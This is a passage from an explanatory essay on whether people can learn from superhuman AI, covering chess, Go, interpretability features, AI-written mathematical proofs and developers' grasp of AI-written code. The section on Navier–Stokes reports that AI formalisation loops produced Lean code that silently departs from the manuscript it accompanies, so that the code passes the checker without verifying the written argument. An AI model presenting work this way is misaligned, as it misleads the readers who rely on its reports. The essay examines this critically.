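All four players improved. The researchers randomly assigned the puzzles to the first and last phases, so the later ones were not systematically easier. But with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, the later ones could still have been easier by chance. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of the ten changes would be rises about one time in 18.

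Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error indicates how much the average might vary by chance, and one this small would make chance a very unlikely explanation for the gain. But their counts of rises and falls imply a standard error of at least about 0.32, so the evidence that the players improved is moderate, and weaker than the paper suggests.

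It is harder to tell what the players learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the teaching may have prompted them to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general, but think this is less likely with players this strong, who routinely look for such moves. A control group of players who studied random AlphaZero positions could have settled the question, and the researchers had made the same comparison with their student networks. It would also have brought the study closer to testing Michie's ultra-strong criterion.

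The scoring may also have missed some learning. After the teaching, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, which counted as a wrong answer. The preprint suggests that old habits may have overridden what the players had learned. Players may also recognise a new idea without trusting it enough to play it.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that drawing statistical conclusions would require a larger study. No one appears to have published a replication with human players. Other researchers cannot reproduce the extraction exactly, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, but they could apply the method to Lc0, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

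A repeat of the study could also include less familiar positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines another chess network, which plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level but falls to near amateur level at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces. Some of what such a network has learned may therefore apply only to positions like those it was trained on, and a grandmaster who learned it from ordinary puzzles could not tell that it was limited in this way.

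### Go players after AlphaGo

There is much more data on the board game Go, though none of it comes from an experiment. In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol, and other superhuman programs appeared the next year. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman program, to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's best alternative. By this measure, the quality of human play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply.

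Professionals also began to leave known sequences earlier. For each game, Shin and colleagues identified the first move that created a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their data. Before 2016, these novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves on the study's quality index. Afterwards, novel moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, which nearly closed the gap.

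Shin and colleagues tested whether the professionals had simply memorised the programs' moves. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21, 99% of games no longer follow any sequence played before. Players also responded better after an opponent had departed from the program's preferred line. These results make it unlikely that the players only recited whole sequences. But a player can memorise a pattern in one corner and reuse it in a new whole-board position, so the tests don't fully separate understanding from skilful imitation.

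The programs are the most likely cause of the improvement, given its timing, but there was no comparable group of professionals without access to them. Another measure started to change earlier. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) estimated how strongly the unsettled areas of a board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This "tension" began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. Programs that used search similar to AlphaGo's had appeared around 2006, so AlphaGo may have sped up a change already under way. Higher tension doesn't necessarily mean better play, and human error rates still climb as fights accumulate in the middle of the game.

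In all of this, people learned from examples. A Go program can show a professional its preferred move, the estimated chance of winning and a likely continuation, but the player has to work out the principle. Players can learn this way even when nobody can state the principle. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) write in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people have yet to understand the general concept behind AlphaGo's famous 37th move in its second game against Lee.

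The Go studies are therefore evidence that experts can learn from a superhuman system, but not that explanations in words would teach them more. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests that learning might speed up now that models can give reasons for their moves in English, but Shin and colleagues' data end in 2021, before such models were available. An explanation could save a player from studying hundreds of examples, but it might not reflect how the program actually chose its move. Examples avoid that risk because they show the program's own moves.

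### Reading concepts out of scientific models

To find many concepts at once, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a small number of "features" out of thousands. Because only a few features are active at a time, each one often corresponds to something recognisable. Researchers identify what it is by looking at the inputs that activate the feature most.

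In 2025 the developers of Evo 2, a network trained on DNA sequences, reported using this tool to find features that respond to the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of genes, and others that correspond to structural elements of proteins. They recognised these features by comparing them with what biologists already knew. They did not run a study in which biologists learned an unfamiliar feature.

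Schut and colleagues make a related but more general complaint that most research on the inner workings of networks looks for concepts that people and machines share. In biology, the features that match nothing in the textbooks might be the valuable ones, but they are also the hardest to tell from noise.

Following the approach of the chess study, researchers could collect sequences that strongly activate such a feature, check that another network learns something useful from them, and ask biologists to study some and classify the rest. Scoring the answers would be harder than in chess, where AlphaZero's move is a reasonable standard because AlphaZero plays better than any person. A DNA model has no record of outperforming people on open biological questions, so researchers would need laboratory experiments to find out whether the model or the biologist was right.

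### New words for machine concepts

If no existing word matches a machine's concept, using one anyway may mislead people. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a language model whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The name encourages people to assume that the unit represents sentiment as they understand it. A new word would remind them that the unit's concept only partly matches theirs and that they still have to find out where the two differ.

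They therefore propose coining words for machine concepts and for human concepts that people want machines to learn. A useful word has to be general enough to apply often and specific enough to tell the listener something. Unlike a paragraph of description, a word can also combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat".

In a first trial, the researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and they trained only the lists for the new words. One word stood for a human idea of how long an answer should be, and another for variety among answers. When a prompt contained these words, the model's responses changed as intended. A third word stood for the model's own notion of a good answer, and people could use it in prompts to see what kinds of answers the model rates highly.

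Hewitt and colleagues respond to two objections. The first is that existing language is enough, since a long description can convey any concept. They accept that this may be possible but think such descriptions are too cumbersome for regular use. The second is that larger models will come to share human concepts, so the problem will disappear. They reply that the gap is more likely to widen once machines surpass people, because people do not yet have the concepts behind abilities they lack.

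The trials with length and variety show that a model can respond correctly to a new word, which is easier to establish than whether a person understands one. Hewitt and colleagues note that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it. They cite the chess study as proof that machine concepts are "alien, but learnable", but a study of four players with no control group cannot support so firm a conclusion. That study also didn't need new words, because grandmasters are used to learning from puzzles.

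Both papers draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best what is just beyond their current ability. Schut and colleagues chose champions because they were the players most likely to be able to learn AlphaZero's ideas, and expect that other players might need to be taught differently. A name for the bishop manoeuvre would be of little use to a club player who didn't know the simpler ideas it depends on.

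## Making AI-written mathematical proofs understandable

Every step of a proof is already written out, on the page or in code, so it doesn't have to be extracted the way knowledge does from scientific models and chess programs. But a proof can still be nearly impossible to learn from, because the steps may fill millions of lines and nobody arranged them for a reader. Once mathematicians know that a proof is correct, they still have to reorganise it, simplify it and connect it to the rest of mathematics. Terence Tao, a Fields Medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, calls this work "proof digestion".

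Mathematicians first have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem they had in mind, and then that the readable paper and the formal proof contain the same argument. Next they look for the main idea, rebuild the proof around natural concepts, connect it to earlier work and reuse it. If they skip the early steps, they may spend months studying an argument that no computer has checked.

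Until recently, few proofs were formally checked. The Indian Express reports that formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had formalised a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines.

### The results of autumn 2026

On 8 September OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that the equations break down after a finite time. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, which would have cost roughly $6–10 million at OpenAI's public prices. Guillen's *Happy, those able to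 know the causes of things* (2026) notes that the result is for the equations "with forcing", in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, allows such a force in its official description of the problem.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), it had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. On 7 October it withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript.

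On 20 November, the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper on Navier–Stokes blow-up without an outside force. The table gives the latest reported status of each result.

| Result | What the public received | Confirmed | Unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with forcing (OpenAI) | 166-page manuscript and Lean code | The Lean code compiles | The argument in the manuscript |
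| October release (OpenAI) | 722 manuscripts, 3 since withdrawn | 300 of the remaining 719 results have Lean proofs | Whether the formal statements match the original problems; the other 419 results |
| Navier–Stokes without forcing (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | 79-page paper and a code repository | Nothing yet by outsiders | The formal statement; a numerical certificate that the authors have not released |
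| Riemann Hypothesis (Alpöge) | Four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean | Both the statement and the proof | A complete explanation for people |

OpenAI also said on 26 October that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, another of the Clay Institute's prize problems. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Other mathematicians cannot check the proof or learn from it until OpenAI releases it.

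### Checking the statement

Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, as the Hindustan Times explains, so a person has to check that this statement matches the intended problem. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If someone typing it into Lean accidentally added the condition that n is less than 2, no number would meet both conditions, so there would be nothing to prove and Lean would accept a proof of a line or two. Real mistakes, such as a definition that differs from the usual one in a single case, are harder to spot.

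The Riemann proof has an advantage here, because other people wrote its statement before Alpöge began. The hypothesis was already in Mathlib, the library of formal mathematics that Lean users share, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reports. Mathlib's version states that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The zeta function is infinite at 1, but a function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives it one there. The exception for 1 keeps that value from affecting the hypothesis.

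The Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof on 21 November. They used several checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden assumption, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

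Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the October release matched the original problems. Some of the statements are easy to inspect. The statement of one result, which limits where the zeros of the zeta function can lie, takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. But a problem from a field that Mathlib barely covers may need dozens of new definitions, and an error in any of them could change what the theorem means.

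### When the paper and the code disagree

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript with the accompanying Lean code and finds places where the mathematics differs. Because OpenAI published the two together, readers could easily assume that the code verified the manuscript.

They trace such mismatches to the way AI systems formalise proofs. The system starts with a theorem already stated in Lean and a proof written in ordinary mathematical language. It drafts Lean code using the written proof as a guide, runs the checker, and revises the draft until the checker accepts it. Nothing in this loop tests whether the code still follows the written argument. If that argument contains a mistake, the system can get its code accepted only by departing from the argument.

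The researchers demonstrated this with a false proof of a true statement from school algebra, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1 and the polynomial is 1. When they asked OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it returned code that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the code, but the written proof was still wrong.

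In the Navier–Stokes manuscript, one mismatch concerns an estimate about an operator N, which differentiates a function F in a fixed direction, and its inverse N⁻¹. The manuscript states that

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

where ‖F‖ₘ is the largest value that F or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches, ignoring signs, and C does not depend on F. The closest estimate in the Lean code has m + 5 in place of m + 4. It is weaker, because anyone who wants to use it must control one more derivative of F.

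The difference comes from how the two proofs sum a series. Both split F into waves, each with a frequency k that is a pair of whole numbers. Applying N⁻¹ can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |k|, while control of four extra derivatives of F makes the waves smaller by a factor of about |k|⁴. The manuscript therefore sums terms of size 1/|k|³, and the total is finite because the number of frequencies at a distance r from zero grows only in proportion to r. The Lean code relies on a separate lemma that sums terms of size 1/|k|⁴, which uses a fifth derivative.

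Another mismatch occurs in a proof that two solutions of the equations must be identical. The manuscript bounds an integral involving the pressure in terms of B alone, where B measures how large the difference between the two velocities is in a given region. The bound in the Lean code also contains A, which measures how steeply that difference varies. The manuscript has an inequality that limits B in terms of A, but not A in terms of B, so it can't be used to derive the manuscript's bound from the Lean one. The manuscript cites a published theorem for this step, while the Lean code uses a fact that is easier to prove but introduces an extra derivative, which is why A appears. Lean code can't simply cite the literature, so avoiding the theorem probably saved the AI system a good deal of work.

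The researchers checked both passages by hand and also asked GPT-6 Astra about them, and it pointed out the differences in about three minutes each time. They had told the model which lemma or equation they suspected was mistranslated, so the trial does not show that it could find mismatches unaided.

Because of the mismatches, the Lean code does not verify the argument in the manuscript, which is the one people are trying to read. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the manuscript is wrong, and the mismatches do not cast doubt on the theorem, since the code proves it in a different way. OpenAI replied, in the Hindustan Times's paraphrase, that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. This fits the company's description of the code as a formalisation of the manuscript's "results", which leaves open whether the arguments match. But if there are two proofs, only the one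 in the code has been formally checked, and the manuscript still needs human referees.

Translating the Lean proof back into English would not remove the difficulty, because somebody would then have to check the new translation. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns all possible texts, so specialists can still compare one lemma with one piece of code. Bastounis and colleagues did this themselves, and they describe the work as delicate and very time-consuming.

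### Looking for the main idea

Two weeks after OpenAI released its manuscript, mathematicians told NPR they had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, complained that it does not indicate which parts are important and which are routine. Authors normally do this in passing, by remarking that one lemma is standard and the next is the difficult one. Without such remarks, a reader has to treat all 166 pages as equally likely to contain the key idea. Gómez-Serrano still thinks the proof could advance the field after "some serious re-writing".

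The Riemann proof is even less readable. Alpöge first tried to produce a version for people, but it grew to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. His short note at least gives specialists a starting point. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the argument uses a chain of "theta lifts", which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another, and that Claude suggested the chain's length. Rubinstein's working guide was an early attempt to work out the argument's outline.

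The idea behind the proof may be much shorter than the code. The Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge admitted the code "is full of garbage" and expects most of his argument to become unnecessary once somebody finds a simpler route. The formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem supports his view to some extent. Specialists have understood the proof since the 1990s, yet Claude's version has 13 million lines. Much of that length must therefore come from how AI systems write Lean and from the detail that Lean requires.

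People also edited one of the AI-written proofs in OpenAI's October release to make it more readable, according to kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (2026). The release contained two manuscripts showing that the zeta function has no zeros beyond a fixed boundary. The edited one put the boundary at 11/12, a weaker result than the other's 7/8. Alexander Dunn, a mathematician at Georgia Tech, said in October that he believed the edited paper was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it. The editing may have helped, but Dunn also had an advantage over most readers because the proof used techniques he had helped develop.

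### Digesting proofs with AI

In a few cases, AI systems have helped mathematicians turn a difficult proof into a clearer one. *An Equidistribution Conjecture for Quotient-Closed and Submodule-Closed Subcategories* (Enomoto, 2026) gives an unusually full account of one. This abstract algebra paper shows that two ways of counting certain families of objects agree in several cases. AI systems drafted or revised almost all of its text and made essential contributions to most of its proofs.

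In July 2026 Enomoto asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a paper and received something closer to an archive of proofs, which he threw away. For the next attempt he decided the paper's organisation in advance. He objected to unexplained terms and to arguments that a reader could follow only with the whole proof already in mind, and he asked the AI about every step he could not yet explain. The AI's rewrites in response to his questions simplified several proofs and gave others a more unified form.

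He also asked the model to formalise the paper, which took eight days. The work exposed gaps in two arguments that several separate AI reviews had missed. On 9 August, a comparison of the code with the manuscript showed that two branches of the main theorem still depended on extra assumptions that the paper did not make. Further work removed those assumptions within a day. Bastounis and colleagues looked for this kind of mismatch in OpenAI's work, but here the author found it before publishing.

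Formalisation can lead to a better proof, because a method that is awkward to formalise gives people a reason to look for another. *Banach Lattices and Phase Retrieval* (de Dios Pont, Liehr and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from work on recovering a signal from measurements that record its strength but not its phase. One proof was extremely difficult to formalise in Lean, so the researchers spent a long time using language models to look for a simpler one. The new proof was more elementary but, in their words, "perhaps less illuminating", and they published both. The easiest proof to formalise may therefore not be the best one for teaching people.

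The same group wanted to extend another result from a single special case to many functions and any number of dimensions. They worked in stages, giving the model the verified proof of each stage before developing the next with it. This took about six weeks, roughly as long as they think writing the proof by hand would have taken, but they found the process more instructive and enjoyable.

Both accounts come from people who chose to work with AI, and neither includes a test of what anyone learned. The mathematicians also knew their fields and directed the work from the start. But Alpöge had limited mastery of some of the mathematics his proof relies on, so he was less able to ask the questions that helped Enomoto.

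### Connecting and reusing results

Other mathematicians can use a result before anyone understands its proof. For example, the verified Riemann proof makes every theorem that assumed the hypothesis unconditional. Four other papers in the October release cited the 7/8 result about the zeta function, and Leech and colleagues found a follow-up paper outside the release. A few weeks later, the proof of the full hypothesis made the 7/8 boundary obsolete. The method in the 7/8 paper, which makes two existing techniques compatible, may still be useful elsewhere, but only to people who understand it.

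Reuse without understanding also spreads mistakes. One October manuscript claims that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof depends on two other results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. The three withdrawn papers had failed because of this kind of dependence.

Formal libraries reduce this risk. Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, lists a new registry of verified results called Palomar, and a library called Tau Ceti, in which AI systems write the mathematics and people decide what it should cover. A later proof can safely build on a result in such a library if the result is stated correctly. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports that Tao has suggested something similar, with people refining libraries of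 rough, automatically generated proofs. Without this refinement, the library would only let machine-written proofs cite one another, and people wouldn't learn from it.

### Who does the work

Cohn (2026) takes the title of *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* from programmers' term for the extra work that a hasty solution leaves for later. He thinks answers are valuable mainly for the understanding that comes with them, and that nobody can acquire deep understanding passively, even from an excellent teacher or book. People have to explore and rebuild an idea for themselves, so a discovery requires a large collective effort afterwards. Human authors usually do part of this work by cleaning up their own messy first versions. AI systems often leave that cleanup to others, who receive less credit for it than the person who solved the problem.

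Cohn argues that writing down an impenetrable solution "is barely progress at all". His example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem about whole numbers. Cohn has not studied the proof and assumes for the sake of argument that it is valid, but it has had little of the influence one would expect because other mathematicians have been unable to fully understand it.

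The American mathematician William Thurston similarly argued in his 1994 essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics. They have no "abstract production quota" of theorems to meet, he wrote, in a passage quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. The essay describes how, as a young man, he quickly proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and how other mathematicians began leaving the field within a few years. He thought they left because they had heard he was "cleaning it out" and because his papers were hard for outsiders to follow, not because he had exhausted the field. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining the background, and many others joined in.

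Tao fears a similar effect from AI. In a lecture at the California Institute of Technology on 9 October, he compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide people as they explore but are not their destination, according to The Indian Express. People who work slowly towards a solution develop expertise and learn from failed attempts, and they miss these benefits when a machine goes straight to the answer. After the Riemann proof, he compared the method to "strip-mining" and said that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from the proof.

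András Juhász, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, defends the opposite view in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who refuse a cure because AI found it without the usual years of experiments. He argues that solving mathematical problems sooner is a gain if they matter to the public, and that mathematicians should explain why they work on them if they don't. He adds that people can study a proof and its techniques after it appears, and that most solved problems lead to deeper ones. Calegari made a similar point about the Riemann proof when he wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin."

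Juhász's comparison works best where the answer is useful by itself. A cure helps patients even if nobody understands it, but a theorem in pure mathematics often helps people mainly by changing how they think. He also assumes that the AI produces a proof people can read, and OpenAI's manuscript disappointed its readers in this respect. But he mainly argues against keeping AI away from certain problems, which Cohn does not propose. Cohn spent years on a problem that Maryna Viazovska eventually solved, and he says her solution clearly benefited everyone, including him, because it opened up so much further work.

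Their disagreement therefore depends largely on whether people will return to the difficult proofs and digest them. Cohn expects the rules about credit to change, perhaps quickly. Ng (2026) argues in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs* that they should, although he opposes any use of language models. OpenAI has set up an outside advisory group to help review and circulate its results, but the group has no say over how fast the company produces them. The Riemann proof is famous enough to attract readers anyway, but many of the October manuscripts are not, and their readers may need other reasons to take on the work.

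## Understanding code that an AI wrote

Lean is a programming language, so a mathematician facing 17 million lines of machine-written proof has much the same problem as a developer facing a machine-written program. Stan Letovsky, who wrote his PhD thesis on program understanding in the 1980s, draws on this similarity in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026) to ask what mathematicians can learn from software about making proofs readable. But most software has no check as strong as Lean's. Developers run tests, which cover only the cases somebody thought of. Customers also keep asking for changes, and somebody has to understand the program well enough to make them.

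### What there is to understand

Someone who understands a program knows its purpose, how its parts work together, the reasons for its design and where it is likely to fail. The earlier explanation of the calendar function covered the first three but not how it can fail. For example, JavaScript numbers the months from 0, so a developer who passes JavaScript's month numbers to the function gets the weekday for the previous month and no error message. Even 0 produces an answer, because Python reads position −1 in a list as the last entry, which here belongs to December.

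A careful reader can work out a program's structure from its code, but its purpose and the reasons it was written that way may not be in the code at all. Developers have traditionally known these things because they wrote the program or could ask the person who did.

For his thesis, Letovsky analysed what programmers said aloud while they maintained software. He also built a system that recognised "motifs", patterns that programmers use repeatedly. It translated a program into lambda calculus, a minimal notation for functions, and searched it for matches with a library of known motifs. It then replaced each match with, in effect, a call to a named routine. In the calendar function, such a system could replace "year//4 - year//100 + year//400" with a routine called "leap_years", which is shorter and uses an idea the reader already has.

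Letovsky therefore suggests size, excluding anything in a shared library, as one measure of how comprehensible a program or proof is. By this measure, an AI system makes its output harder to follow when it repeats a pattern many times instead of defining it once. He says there may be other criteria, and the calendar function shows why they are needed. It is only a few lines long, but its table of twelve numbers is puzzling until somebody explains it.

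### Learning a new library with and without AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether developers learn less from a task when an AI helps with it. The task used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. All 52 participants had used Python for more than a year, but none had used Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the complete solution on request.

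Participants had 35 minutes for two exercises. In the first, they wrote a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran. In the second, they retrieved records and handled the errors caused by missing ones. Everyone received written instructions and was told to finish as fast as possible. Immediately afterward, they took a quiz without AI. It had 14 questions, worth 27 points, on seven Trio concepts. Participants had to find errors, say what a piece of code does or explain a principle. Shen and Tamkin left out code writing because anyone can fix a syntax error with a quick search.

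In the first pilot study, 35% of the control group, who were supposed to work without AI, used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter still did, despite stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the effect is large, at 0.74 standard deviations (the difference between the two averages divided by the spread of scores). If AI made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in a hundred. The groups differed most on finding errors and least on reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone.

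Participants took about 23 minutes with AI and 25 without, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.391). Some of those with AI spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant. But four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second exercise, while everyone with AI finished it, so the time limit may have shrunk the measured difference.

From the screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using the assistant.

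| Use of the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |

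The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly what the control group scored, and the other twelve averaged about 33%. Asking for explanations may have protected learning, but participants chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious or capable ones may have both asked better questions and done better on the quiz. Anthropic says the analysis does not establish a causal link. The groups are also tiny. Of the 25 people whose recordings were available, 21 asked for an explanation at least once, so asking once evidently wasn't enough to score well.

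Random assignment makes the main result much firmer than the patterns, but the result covers a narrow situation. A quiz taken minutes after a 35-minute task cannot show whether the gap would last. Developers who used AI might catch up the next time they needed Trio, or they might hand that task to the AI as well and fall further behind. The control group scored higher at every level of experience, so the result does not seem limited to beginners. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had at least seven years of coding experience. The quiz tested knowledge of the library, so a developer could have failed it and still known what their own program did.

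### Knowing one's own program

Until recently, researchers had little reason to test separately whether people understood the programs they produced, because those who wrote a program usually knew what was in it. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, examined a survey of 95 experiments on code comprehension and found none that measured how well participants understood their own code.

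The researchers filled this gap with an experiment on 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java program alone and another with a chat assistant. For a third task, they only read the description. The researchers then planted four faults in each of the participant's two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants did not know beforehand that they would have to search for faults.

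| | Own code | Code produced with AI | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

Prompting an assistant and fitting its output into a program therefore teaches a developer something about the code, but less than writing it does. Participants saved about ten minutes by using the assistant and spent only half a minute longer looking for faults. But they also missed more faults, and a fault that reaches customers can take far more than ten minutes to deal with.

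Part of the advantage of writing the code came from memory. Participants said they spotted 59% of the faults they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% of those in the AI-assisted code. This advantage from memory will probably shrink over the months before a developer returns to a program. But each task involved a single method (a named block of code), which a developer can reread in a minute or two, so the gap may be wider for programs too long to reread.

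In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of AI help by asking 54 computer science students to build a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half had an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, a restriction similar to the guardrails in some AI tutors. Afterwards, the students answered questions about their own code, seeing only the parts shown in the questions.

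| Question | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names occur in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Students who had used the agent did only slightly better than chance at recognising their own code. That is mostly a failure of memory, and a developer can look code up. The 23-point gap on questions about the purpose of a piece of code is more worrying. But the two groups were equally good at predicting the effect of a change, the skill that maintenance depends on most. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that working with an agent still teaches people how a website behaves.

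The students then had to add coloured symbols, a reset button and a new way to win, this time with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent scored about four percentage points higher, but the margin of error runs from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. Balepur and colleagues argue that the agent had left its users with a more complete program but a poorer grasp of it, and that these two effects cancelled out. Their statistical analysis fits this account but can't prove it, because the researchers didn't assign students to understand more or less.

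### Larger programs and other people's code

Professional developers mostly change existing programs, and working out how the parts interact can take more than half of their time. *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 15 graduate students added one feature to a web application of about 3,800 lines without GitHub's Copilot assistant, then another with it. With Copilot, they finished the first part of the job in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests instead of 4.2. Their scores on questions about the application did not differ reliably (52% without Copilot and 48% with it, p = 0.59).

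This result is milder than Shen and Tamkin's, but a study of 15 people could miss a considerable effect in either direction. Everyone used Copilot second, when they already knew the application, so one might have expected their scores to rise. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first answer, then scored 5 out of 15 on the questions.

The students who understood more went back an average of 10.8 times to read code they had written or inserted, compared with 2.3 times for the rest. They also spent less of their time reading Copilot's replies, 8% compared with 24%. Rereading may have helped them understand the code, or they may have found rereading more worthwhile because they already followed it.

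Experienced developers can also end up with working code that they can't explain. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) observed ten professionals who used a coding agent to add features to an unfamiliar application of 67,000 lines. One passed 112 of 136 tests but scored 0 out of 14 for explaining the work, and said, "I didn't really look at any files." Another passed only 31 tests but scored 10. For the other eight, passing tests and understanding the work went together. The four who did well on both rarely opened the code. They spent about a quarter of the session watching the agent work and often tried out the running application, so reading every line may not be the only way to learn how a change works. Screen recordings can't show what a person is paying attention to, so the researchers suggest eye tracking.

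Several results are more favourable to AI. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues in which 21 participants understood code about equally well with and without AI, although those who let the AI take the lead struggled to apply what they had learned to other situations. *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (2025) describes a course where two groups of students took turns using ChatGPT. The groups did not differ reliably on concept questions after the first assignment, but the group using ChatGPT did better after the second. This difference is weak evidence because it only just passes the usual significance threshold (p = 0.046) and there were two chances to find one.

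An assistant designed to explain code might also help developers understand it more than one designed to write it. In *TARS*, Todisco, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that adapts its explanations to the developer's expertise, and their 18 participants completed comprehension tasks 26% faster with it. Developers surveyed for *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) reported getting to know unfamiliar programs in hours, but these are their own impressions.

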